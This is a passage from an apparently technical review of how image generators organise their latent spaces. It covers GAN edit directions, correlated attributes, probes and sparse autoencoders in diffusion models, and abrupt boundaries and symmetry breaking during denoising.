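A typical description mentioned several changes, such as snow, a darker sky and colder weather. To separate them, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that each direction is roughly the sum of one vector per word. They put the directions in the rows of a matrix D, and recorded in a matrix W which words each description contained. Ridge regression then gives the word vectors as the rows of

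E = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀD

I is the identity matrix, and λ keeps the vectors of rare words small. Suppose people describe d₁ as "darker", d₂ as "darker, snow" and d₃ as "snow". With λ = 0, the vector for "darker" is (2d₁ + d₂ − d₃)/3. If d₂ is exactly d₁ + d₃, this vector equals d₁, so the regression has removed the snow component of d₂.

They then tested the word vectors on new participants, who saw an original image and four edited versions and chose the version that matched a word. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

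| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New codes, same kind of scene | 60% | 76% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| Two words combined | 40% | 44% | 51% | 41% | 44% |
| A different kind of scene | 37% | 39% | 43% | 37% | 39% |

The first result is solid evidence that many words correspond to reusable directions. If participants either recognised the right image or guessed at random, their 66% accuracy means they recognised it about 55% of the time. They did better than chance on 94% of the words. Among the most frequent words, participants recognised attributes (mostly colour and light) 79% of the time, objects 64% and spatial properties 47%. In kitchens, they always recognised "blue" but picked the right image for "angle" only 13% of the time.

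Transfer to a different kind of scene was much weaker. People recognised the target 39% of the time on average, which corresponds to real recognition in only about 19% of cases, although Schwettmann and colleagues write that people recognised it a majority of the time. Transfer worked best for words people had used for both kinds of scene. Many of BigGAN's word directions seem to depend on the scene in which people described them, whereas a person can apply "brighter" to a kitchen or a lake.

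Schwettmann and colleagues combined two words by averaging their vectors. People chose the correct image 44% of the time, a stronger result than it looks because two of the three wrong options contained one of the two words. People who chose wrongly usually picked one of those two. Some combinations, such as "purple" and "people", worked even though the words had never appeared together in a description.

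Random directions can also be easy to name. In a separate comparison, ten people described each of 600 directions per method, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were in meaning. The score was 0.393 for the layer-selective directions, 0.375 for random directions and 0.343 for GANSpace. People agreed slightly more about random directions than about GANSpace's principal components, which fits Wang and Ponce's survey result for random directions. People can name almost any visible change, so the vocabulary reflects their categories at least as much as the generator's.

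### Correlated attributes

In the latent space of PGGAN, correlations between attributes largely determine the angles between their directions. Suppose that two attribute scores are n₁ᵀz and n₂ᵀz, and that the numbers in z are independent with variance 1. Each score then has variance 1, and their covariance is n₁·n₂, the sum of the products of matching entries. The correlation between the attributes is therefore equal to the cosine of the angle between their directions. Shen and colleagues measured both in PGGAN:

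| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation among generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the study, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) added the training photographs and found very similar correlations there. This is good evidence that training statistics set these angles, but the same network scored real and generated faces, so its biases would appear in both. The correlations also differ between training sets, with smile and gender unrelated in CelebA-HQ, the celebrity photographs used for PGGAN, but correlated in FFHQ, the more varied collection used for StyleGAN.

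To change age without adding glasses, Shen and colleagues subtract the shared part of the two directions:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Let n₁ = (1, 0) be the age direction and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8) the glasses direction. Since n₁·n₂ = 0.6, the component of n₁ along n₂ is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting this from n₁ gives (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the glasses direction because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. Adding this new vector to a latent code raises the age score by 0.64, whereas adding n₁ raises it by 1, so the same ageing needs a larger step. In PGGAN, this correction let Shen and colleagues make faces older without making them more male, and add glasses without changing age or gender.

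The correction changes the edit but not the generator, so randomly generated faces still show the old correlation. It also protects only attributes that someone has measured. In one example, the corrected edit left the hair mixed up with the background because none of the directions used in the correction covered either.

In StyleGAN's W space, the correction fails for a different reason. Moving a code along the age direction adds glasses even though that direction is almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so subtracting the glasses component barely changes it. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model learned age and glasses as a single combined style in W.

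Directions with no visible effect could produce the same result. Wang and Ponce point out that adding such a direction to a semantic direction changes its angle to other directions but barely changes the edit. Two directions can therefore be perpendicular even if they change the same attribute. Suppose the first number in a code controls age, the second controls glasses and the third does nothing. The vectors (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) are perpendicular, because 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, yet both add glasses.

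The side effects can also be asymmetric. When Shen and colleagues aged PGGAN faces, the eyeglasses score barely changed, but adding glasses raised the age score considerably. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot capture this difference on its own.

Directions found without labels can also be entangled. One that Park and colleagues found added a beard but also turned a woman into a man. They attribute this to the rarity of bearded women in the training data. People have presumably also learned to associate beards with men, so the error is consistent with the latent space reflecting either perceptual structure or only training-data statistics.

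### How far a direction reaches

Even a well-separated direction works only over a limited range. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured this range for simple edits that a computer can perform exactly, such as zooming, shifting and recolouring. They learned each direction w by minimising the average value of

L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α))

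The edit function makes the target, for example by cropping and enlarging the generated image. L is the pixel difference between that target and the image generated from the shifted code. The method requires no labels. Using LPIPS for L gave similar results.

In BigGAN, one direction turned red sports cars blue but had little effect on fire engines, which are nearly always red in photographs. A brightness direction turned an erupting volcano into a dormant one, while the Alps only changed between night and day. For zooming, shifting and brightness, Jahanian and colleagues compared how far they could change the attribute in each of 100 object classes with how much it varied in that class's training images. Laptops, which appear at many sizes, had a much wider zoom range than robins.

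| Edit | Correlation, straight path | Correlation, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical shift | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Zoom | 0.37 | 0.60 |

These correlations support a role for training statistics, but variability in the data accounts for only 8% to 36% of the differences between classes (the squared correlations). In the studies of attributes such as pose and brightness, the data are also rarely the only factor. Jahanian and colleagues note that photographers prefer certain standard views. A generator that cannot move a dog out of the frame may therefore have learned how people prefer to compose pictures, rather than how they see.

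Changing the training images is a stronger test than comparing classes. Jahanian and colleagues trained a small GAN on a set of handwritten digits plus shifted, zoomed and otherwise edited copies. The GAN's digits kept their shape over larger edits, and training the direction together with the generator reduced the errors further. This shows that more varied data can extend the range of a direction for digits, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, none of their methods produced realistic edits.

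Generators can also produce combinations that are absent from their training data. Schwettmann and colleagues added snow to an image of a medina, although the training photographs of medinas contained none. StyleGAN can turn faces green without changing their shape, while colour edits in BigGAN often change the scene's content too. Green faces do not occur naturally in StyleGAN's training data, so variation in face colour there cannot explain why the model can make them. The network's design is a likely reason, since StyleGAN can recolour a face through its finest layers without altering the layers that control its shape.

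## What probes and sparse autoencoders find inside generators

Changing a latent code shows what a generator can vary, but not how the network represents it. A generated face might look older because one internal variable changed, or because thousands of small changes combined. To find out which, researchers examine the network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

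Researchers use three main tools to study generators, and each supports a different claim. Matching single units to objects shows that a unit's activity and an object tend to occur together. A successful probe shows that a layer contains particular information in a simple form. A sparse autoencoder shows that a few learned features at a time are enough to rebuild the activity. To show that the network uses what these tools find when it makes an image, researchers also have to change the activity and see how the image changes.

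### Units that match objects

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined versions of PGGAN that generate rooms and churches. Each unit in these networks outputs a coarse grid of numbers. The team enlarged a unit's grid to the size of the image and marked where its values passed a threshold. They then compared the marked area with the area of an object, such as a table, as labelled by a segmentation network, which assigns objects to pixels. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit is active over 30 pixels, the table covers 40 and the overlap is 20, the score is 20/50 = 0.4.

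One unit in a dining room generator matched tables of many colours, shapes and viewing angles, with a score of 0.34. However, when Bau and colleagues surveyed whole layers, they counted any score above 0.05 as a match, so some matches are loose. Almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many in the middle layers did, and those in the late layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

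To test causation, Bau and colleagues set units to zero. Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only shrank. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator learns to treat an object as optional only if some training scenes lack it, and nearly all bedrooms have windows. This looks like an effect of training statistics, since people can easily imagine a bedroom without a window. The effect of switching units on also depended on the scene. One set of 20 units added a door in a matching style to a building, but nothing to the sky or a tree.

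For each of the 512 units in one layer of a living room generator, five to nine people also described the regions where the unit was most active. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The segmentation network gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and its label matched the people's word for 104. One of the units it could not label was active on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, which are a quirk of the dataset.

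### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used probes to look for scene geometry in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which learned from images without depth information. Each probe computed a weighted sum of a layer's activity at each grid position. Some probes predicted relative depth, as estimated from the finished image by the MiDaS network. Others predicted which pixels belong to the most eye-catching object, as marked by the TRACER network. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer at each of 15 denoising steps, using 246 generated images, and tested the probes on 371 others.

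They scored the foreground predictions with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. They scored the depth predictions by error, so lower is better.

| Activity probed | Step | Foreground (Dice) | Depth (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
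| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The denoising network contains the scene's layout by step 5, when the picture still looks extremely noisy to a person. MiDaS could not estimate depth from the partly denoised images until about step 11. The VAE's poor depth results fit the description of its latents as "advanced pixels".

Chen and colleagues then moved the foreground object without changing the prompt or the starting noise. They shifted its mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, then adjusted the network's activity during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. The median Dice score between the shifted mask and the object in the new image was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original image. A similar edit to depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. This is good evidence that the network uses the activity the probes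 read. It would be stronger if they had also tested equally large random changes to that activity, since their baseline was an unedited image.

The depth result is some evidence that physical scenes are a source of order in generators. But MiDaS infers depth from cues in a single picture, such as blur or an object's height in the frame. A probe trained to copy its estimates could succeed by detecting the same cues, which are image statistics.

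### Why perspective can still be wrong

Generated images often break the rules of perspective. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers to separate real from generated images without using any pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the line segments in the image, and the third a map of how each point relates to the horizon and vanishing points. To rule out reliance on ordinary image artefacts, they tested the classifiers on images that a pixel-based classifier could not sort into real and generated.

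Each classifier's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen generated image as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 across all the tests. On images where the pixel classifier scored about 0.5, the best geometric classifiers still reached 0.80 to 0.84. Classifiers trained on images from Kandinsky 3 also worked on images from four other generators, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on images from DeepFloyd.

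A classifier can score highly by using any difference in geometry, including a harmless bias toward certain views, so a high score does not directly measure perspective errors. But heatmaps of what the classifiers relied on did highlight real mistakes, such as two chairs with shadows from different light sources.

These findings are compatible with Chen's because they concern different levels of precision. The best depth probes used a 16 × 16 grid, so each prediction covered 32 × 32 pixels of the image. That resolution is enough to represent a bed as being in front of a wall. But the edges of the wall and ceiling on opposite sides of the picture must line up with the same vanishing point, and Sarkar and colleagues argue that generators cannot coordinate fine detail over such distances. Rough depth with faulty shadows therefore fits the statistical explanation better than the physical one.

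Both studies used older generators, so current models may make fewer of these errors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and the generators that Sarkar and colleagues tested date from 2023.

### Sparse autoencoders in text-to-image models

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, because a layer can represent more attributes than it has units if each attribute has its own direction in the activity. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It minimises

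Σᵢ ‖hᵢ′ − hᵢ‖² + λ‖sᵢ‖₀

hᵢ is a list of numbers describing the activity at one grid position. The list sᵢ has one coefficient for each learned feature, and most are zero. The reconstructed activity hᵢ′ is the sum of the feature vectors multiplied by their coefficients, plus a constant vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, ‖sᵢ‖₀ is the number of features in use and λ is the penalty for each one.

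Suppose h = (3, 4). The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild it with coefficients 3 and 4, for a penalty of 2λ. The single feature (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it with a coefficient of 5, for a penalty of λ. Learning a separate feature for any combination that occurs often therefore reduces the penalty, so the features depend on the frequencies in the data from the start.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. They kept the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero (TopK), because the number of active features is hard to optimise. They trained a separate autoencoder with 5,120 features for each of four blocks of the denoising network, using images generated from 1.5 million web captions. Features in one block mostly controlled composition, those in another added local details, those in a third changed colour,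 texture and lighting, and those in the fourth had subtle effects that were hard to describe.

GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, labelled the composition features. For each feature, it saw five unrelated images, nine in which the feature was increasingly active and the five in which it was most active, along with copies that hid the inactive areas. It had to describe the feature in a phrase of at most 15 words. Its captions for the other blocks were unsatisfactory. Of the 20 captions that Surkov and colleagues print, at least half name things that shops sell, such as brooches, sneakers and cushions. People can recognise all these categories, but the selection resembles the contents of the web more than any basic division of human vision.

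The researchers activated a feature by adding its vector to the block's output at chosen positions. Activating one feature gave a pirate's face the texture of a tiger. They also subtracted features from a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Subtracting one removed the strings of lights, and subtracting another removed the tents.

A larger test used an empty prompt and activated one composition feature at a time. The images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the caption GPT-4o had written for the feature, compared with 0.21 for images that naturally activated the feature and 0.12 for random images. GPT-4o had not seen the empty-prompt images, so its captions describe what the features cause. The features were less reliable at detecting what their captions describe. On the 100 prompts closest to its caption, a feature was active somewhere in only 60% of the images on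 average, compared with 6% for random prompts.

Surkov and colleagues also copied features from one image into another during generation, for example to make a bunny more like a pig. Features worked better than single neurons for eight of nine kinds of edit, all except deleting objects. But copying the block's whole output without an autoencoder was also highly effective, so successful edits don't show that the features are the network's own units.

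The features also worked in SDXL itself, which takes many more denoising steps. Features from another autoencoder, trained on a fast version of FLUX, also changed images from a slower version, although the evidence for FLUX consists of example pictures.

### Do the features belong to the network?

If they do, two autoencoders trained on the same activity from different random seeds should find the same features, but in language models they often don't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of 131,000 features matched between seeds in Llama 3 8B, and 42% of 32,000 in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features in one run appeared in none of the others, and many unmatched features had convincing descriptions. Matching was worse for larger dictionaries and for autoencoders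 that used the TopK rule, which Surkov and colleagues also used.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in no more than 5%. Removing unstable features had little effect on how well the autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activity, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run. The autoencoders apparently used different axes within it, much as two generators can use rotated versions of the same latent space.

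For image generators, the closest evidence comes from networks that analyse images. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature found by one autoencoder, removed its closest match in an autoencoder trained from a different random seed, and compared how the two removals changed the network's output. Li counted a removal as carrying over if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

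| Network and layer | Features | Removals that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

No removal carried over to an autoencoder whose feature directions were left random, so the matches are not accidents. But most features in the larger dictionaries failed the test, and halving the dictionary at the same layer raised the share that passed from 41% to 70%. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a more stable design for vision models. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that much of that design's apparent stability comes from giving every run the same starting point and from how stability is scored.

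Dictionary size also changes what the features mean. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a language model in which one feature for base64, a way of writing files as text, became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning always splits hierarchies, so splitting is not evidence that the network lacks the general category. This is a fair point, but it makes sparse autoencoders less useful for comparing a generator's categories with human ones, which are hierarchical. A sparse autoencoder cannot show whether a generator groups images at the level of "dog" or "spaniel" if the level depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

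A further problem is that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. One possible reason is that a random network preserves structure already present in its input. An untrained image network might likewise yield features for colours or textures.

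Sparse autoencoders with partly random, frozen weights can also perform nearly as well as fully trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a gap of 3–8% when probes could use several features at once.

Despite the result on untrained networks, trained networks do differ from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that random networks mostly gave features for single words, while the features of trained networks covered a wider range of words in later layers. In Gerasimov's experiments, the share of stable features was far lower in an untrained GPT-2 than in a trained one. The depth probes in Stable Diffusion also performed clearly better on the trained model than on an untrained one. A good label for a feature is therefore weak evidence of learning, and the feature's stability and a comparison with a random network are more informative.

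The labels reflect the labeller's categories. A segmentation network can only assign labels from its list, and GPT-4o's instructions required a phrase for every feature. Li tried to check whether matched features kept the same name across seeds, but the available object labels covered too few features to tell.

### Two networks that draw the same picture

Kumar and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, based on small networks that each draw a single picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose which images to breed from. The other learned to draw the same image through ordinary gradient training. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network altered the picture in ways that made sense to people, such as opening and closing a skull's mouth, while similar changes in the gradient-trained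 network mostly distorted it.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one piece of information in several disconnected places, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. Like the impossibility result for latent codes, the comparison shows that a model's output does not determine its internal organisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms, arguing that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still respond differently to an intervention.

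This result is a clear warning against inferring human-like structure from good images, but weak evidence about large generators. A network trained on one skull gets no examples of another with its mouth open, so its training doesn't reward a separate control for the mouth, whereas a face generator is trained on thousands of mouths. A series of human choices also shaped the better-organised network, and may have favoured designs that varied in sensible ways.

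### Checks for a direction

Five checks would separate a direction that the generator really uses from one that the method or the labeller supplied. The three main studies of generators have passed some of them:

| Check | GAN units | Depth and foreground probes | SDXL Turbo features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes the image as predicted | Yes, for groups of 20 units | Yes | Yes |
| An untrained network does much worse | Indirect: matches increased during training | Yes | None reported |
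| It reappears with other random seeds | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| It works on new data | Partly | Yes, on 371 new images | Yes, including a related model |
| People name it without seeing a proposed label | 201 of 512 units | No, labels came from two networks | No, labels came from GPT-4o |

Retraining the autoencoder or probe with a new seed tests that tool, while retraining the generator with a new seed tests whether the direction depends on accidents of the generator's training. Tests on new data should include images in which the direction is only moderately active. In one case, people labeled a GAN unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most, but across 1,000 images the unit matched ceilings better.

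Blind naming tests need to include random directions, because Schwettmann's participants agreed about random directions almost as often as about carefully chosen ones. The namers should also be able to answer that they see no single change, an option missing from GPT-4o's instructions.

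## Abrupt changes and edges in generated image spaces

A small step in latent space usually changes the picture only slightly, but at some boundaries it turns one kind of picture into another. People also divide gradual series into categories, so a match between a generator's boundaries and people's would be good evidence of perceptual structure. But boundaries also have a purely mathematical cause, which would operate even if nobody had named the categories.

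### Crossing the gaps between kinds of image

The codes of a GAN or VAE follow a distribution without gaps, and the generator is continuous, so a path from the code for a cat to the code for a car gives a series of images that changes without jumps. If the training photographs include cats and cars but nothing in between, some images in the series cannot resemble any training photograph. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) identified this problem in GANs. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) states the general rule that such a generator always produces a connected set of images, so it has to produce some unlike the real ones whenever the real images fall into separate groups.

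The generator can make the false images rare by crossing the gap steeply. To see how steeply, suppose that each image is a single number x and that the training data form two equally common bumps. Each bump is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, one centred at −1 and the other at 1. The code z is a single number from a standard normal distribution. A generator that rises steadily and reproduces the data exactly must send the middle code, z = 0, to the middle of the gap, x = 0. The codes in a short interval dz around 0 become the images in an interval dx, and the two intervals must contain the same probability:

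φ(0) dz = p(0) dx

Here φ(0) = 1/√(2π) is the density of codes at 0, and p(0) = exp(−1/(2σ²))/(σ√(2π)) is the density of the data in the middle of the gap. The slope of the generator is therefore

dx/dz = φ(0)/p(0) = σ·exp(1/(2σ²))

For σ = 0.5, where the bumps overlap, the slope is about 3.7. For σ = 0.2 it is about 54,000.

*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proved that no generator can reproduce these bumps with a smaller maximum slope, however many numbers its code has. If the gap between the bumps is completely empty, no generator with a finite maximum slope can reproduce them.

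The required slope also depends on how common each kind of image is. If one bump holds 90% of the data, the lower limit on the slope falls to 44% of its value for equal bumps. In the one-number example, the crossing then moves from z = 0 to about z = 1.28, where codes are less common. So changing how often each kind of image appears in the training data can move a boundary in latent space without changing the images on either side of it.

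Real generators can't be arbitrarily steep. Developers often limit the slope to stabilise training, as they did with BigGAN and StyleGAN2. Suppose a generator with a maximum slope of 10 has to cross a gap of width 1 between two equally common kinds of image. The crossing takes up an interval of codes at least 0.1 wide, and about 4% of random codes fall in an interval of that width around 0. Moving the crossing to where there are fewer codes would reduce that share, but would also make one kind of image too rare. In the extreme case, the generator drops one kind altogether, which *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* lists among the consequences of the problem. The paper proposes using several generators, one for each group of images.

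A diffusion model's mapping from noise to image can be steep even if no single denoising step is. If each of 50 steps stretches a small difference by 24%, together they multiply it by nearly 50,000. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models could fit separated groups that GANs and VAEs fitted poorly, while the slope of the denoising network stayed fairly small. They also point out that face photographs may not form well-separated groups. If so, face generators are smooth partly because of their subject, and a model that generates everything from lions to mountains shouldn't be expected to be as smooth.

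### Images that fall in the gaps

Diffusion models can still produce in-between images. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a small diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Of the 100 million numbers they then generated, some fell between the clusters, where there were no training data. These errors became rarer with more training data and with a wider gap between clusters. When the training data formed 25 clusters in a square grid, the errors fell only between nearest neighbours.

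The errors come from the network's learned score. Late in denoising, the correct score in a gap points towards the nearer bump, so it changes direction abruptly at the midpoint. The network learns a smoothed version of this change, which leaves a region where the pull towards either bump is too weak. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the exact one and kept the rest of the procedure the same, the in-between samples disappeared, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

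Aithal and colleagues found similar errors in pictures. In one training set, each picture had three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each present half the time. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. These errors are not blends of pixels, so the researchers looked at the bottleneck of the denoising network. In a two-dimensional map of its activity, the pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the exact score, since such maps can distort distances.

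Interpolation might also explain why image generators draw hands with too many or too few fingers. A common explanation is that hands in training photographs are often partly hidden. To test this, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of open and closing hands against a white background. The model still produced hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight, so hidden fingers can't be the whole explanation. Interpolation could produce a six-fingered hand by combining two positions of the same finger, but this remains uncertain because the researchers did not trace any extra finger to two such positions.

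In-between samples can be recognised from the model's predictions during denoising. At each step the model predicts the final image, and this prediction soon settles down for ordinary samples but keeps fluctuating for in-between ones. By measuring the fluctuation, Aithal and colleagues removed at least 95% of the errors in their artificial datasets while keeping at least 95% of the good samples. In a test on about 130 images of hands, they removed 80% of the errors and kept 81% of the good samples.

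Errors such as six-fingered hands fit neither perceptual structure nor training-data statistics, the two main explanations of latent order, because they look wrong to people and were absent from the training data. They seem to come from the network's difficulty in learning abrupt changes, and so from its design and training.

### Lions that turn into mountains

Other diffusion models jump across the gap instead. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, mapped such jumps in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used a deterministic sampler, a denoising procedure in which the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the image. They chose three random starting codes and filled in the plane between them:

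z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀)

Both α and β ranged from 0 to 1. Lobashev and colleagues generated 60,000 images from this plane and did the same for two other sets of codes. The prompt, "High quality picture, 4k, detailed", did not name a subject, so the starting noise determined what the picture showed.

Lobashev and colleagues used the CLIP distances between images to estimate how quickly the images become distinguishable as α and β change. The resulting map had broad regions where pictures changed gradually, with narrow boundaries between them where pictures changed abruptly. At one boundary, changing a coordinate by 0.00001 could turn a lion into a mountain. Magnifying this boundary revealed more patches of lions and mountains, and the pattern looked similar at every scale down to steps of about 10⁻⁸, which the researchers give as the limit of their 16-bit number format. They therefore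 call the boundary fractal.

The two-bump example explains the steepness. Lobashev and colleagues calculate how fast neighbouring points at x = 0 move apart at the end of denoising. The rate is proportional to

1 + (1 − σ²)/σ⁴

This equals 13 for σ = 0.5 and 601 for σ = 0.2, and it grows without limit as the bumps narrow. But the boundary in this example is a single point, so the calculation does not explain a fractal pattern.

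Rounding may account for some of the finest detail. In a 16-bit format, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. If the model stored its starting code in that format, a step of 0.00001 would leave most of the code's numbers unchanged and move a few by much more than intended. Near a very steep boundary, such errors could scatter lions and mountains on both sides of an otherwise smooth line. Repeating the magnification with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers would test this. Contrary to what Lobashev and colleagues suggest, the slope also cannot literally be infinite, because 50 passes through a trained network are a finite chain of continuous functions.

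Whether the map has boundaries depends on how one analyzes the images. Lobashev and colleagues also trained a network called U²-Net to work out α and β from an image's pixels. It did this accurately everywhere, and the map based on it was smooth. Yet they also report that the boundaries were stable across all the feature extractors they tested. Both results can be true because the two methods measure different things. U²-Net can use any small detail to work out α and β, so it succeeds equally well where the picture barely changes and where a lion becomes a mountain. CLIP distances are large only when the content changes. The smooth U²-Net map therefore does not mean that the lion turns into the mountain gradually.

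Adding a little random noise during denoising removed the sharp boundaries in the CLIP map but left the U²-Net map unchanged. With added noise, a code near a boundary sometimes produces a lion and sometimes a mountain, so the average changes gradually even though each picture may still show one or the other.

In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), two generations that began from different starting noise but received the same added noise at each step ended with almost identical faces, a more striking example of the sampler's influence. With this kind of sampler, the starting noise is only part of the latent code, so a map of the starting noise alone can miss the boundaries entirely. For deterministic samplers, studies reviewed in *Golden RPG* (2026) found that the output is very sensitive to the starting noise and that some starting codes are consistently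 better than others for a given prompt.

The boundaries that Lobashev and colleagues found are good evidence that a diffusion model's output can change extremely abruptly across its latent space, but weaker evidence about how people would divide the images, because no viewers took part. The team also used their map to find new paths between pictures, which they judged to be perceptually smoother than straight ones. But the average path length, measured in the features of a vision network, was 3.12 for the new paths and 3.17 for straight ones, a difference much smaller than the variation between paths.

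### Commitments during denoising

Abrupt changes can occur at a boundary between two latent codes, and also over time as a diffusion model generates a single image. At first the image could still become several things, but then its outcome abruptly narrows to one of them. Researchers describe this as symmetry breaking, by analogy with a magnet that becomes magnetised in one direction as it cools.

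Ambrogioni (2023), in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models*, works through a dataset with only two possible values, −1 and 1. Let v be the variance of the noise at some moment. Given a noisy value x, the best estimate of the clean value is tanh(x/v), and the score pulls x towards that estimate. The pull vanishes where the two are equal:

x = tanh(x/v)

When v is greater than 1, the only solution is x = 0, and the sample moves towards this midpoint between the two values. When v falls below 1, the midpoint becomes unstable and two new solutions appear on either side of it, at about ±0.71 when v = 0.8 and ±0.96 when v = 0.5. Near v = 1, a tiny disturbance is enough to determine which value the sample will take.

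Trained image models show signs of the same behaviour. Ambrogioni describes an experiment in which Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) skipped the early part of denoising and started later from suitably adjusted noise. Image quality hardly changed until the starting point passed a critical moment, then declined. Biroli and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for when classes such as dogs and cats separate, and confirmed them on several image datasets. The formulas use the covariance of the training data, a table of how pixel values vary together. Simple training statistics are therefore enough to predict at least the timing of these commitments, without any information about human categories.

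It is less clear how sudden the commitments are. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, added noise to images of different classes and compared the classes' statistics at each step. They report that pairs of classes merge at distinct moments, and that the same moments appear in reverse order during generation. But they count two classes as merged once the difference between them falls below a chosen threshold, which makes the merger look instantaneous even though the difference shrinks smoothly. Their method is still useful. They cut the number of steps for one ImageNet model from 250 to 175, without a measurable loss of quality, by starting generation at the point where the noised images had become statistically indistinguishable from noise.

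Two studies from 2026 examine what happens around the critical moment. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a denoiser that sees only a small patch of an image can remove the noise correctly. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, it could early and late in denoising. It failed during a short period in between, when removing the noise correctly required information from the whole picture.

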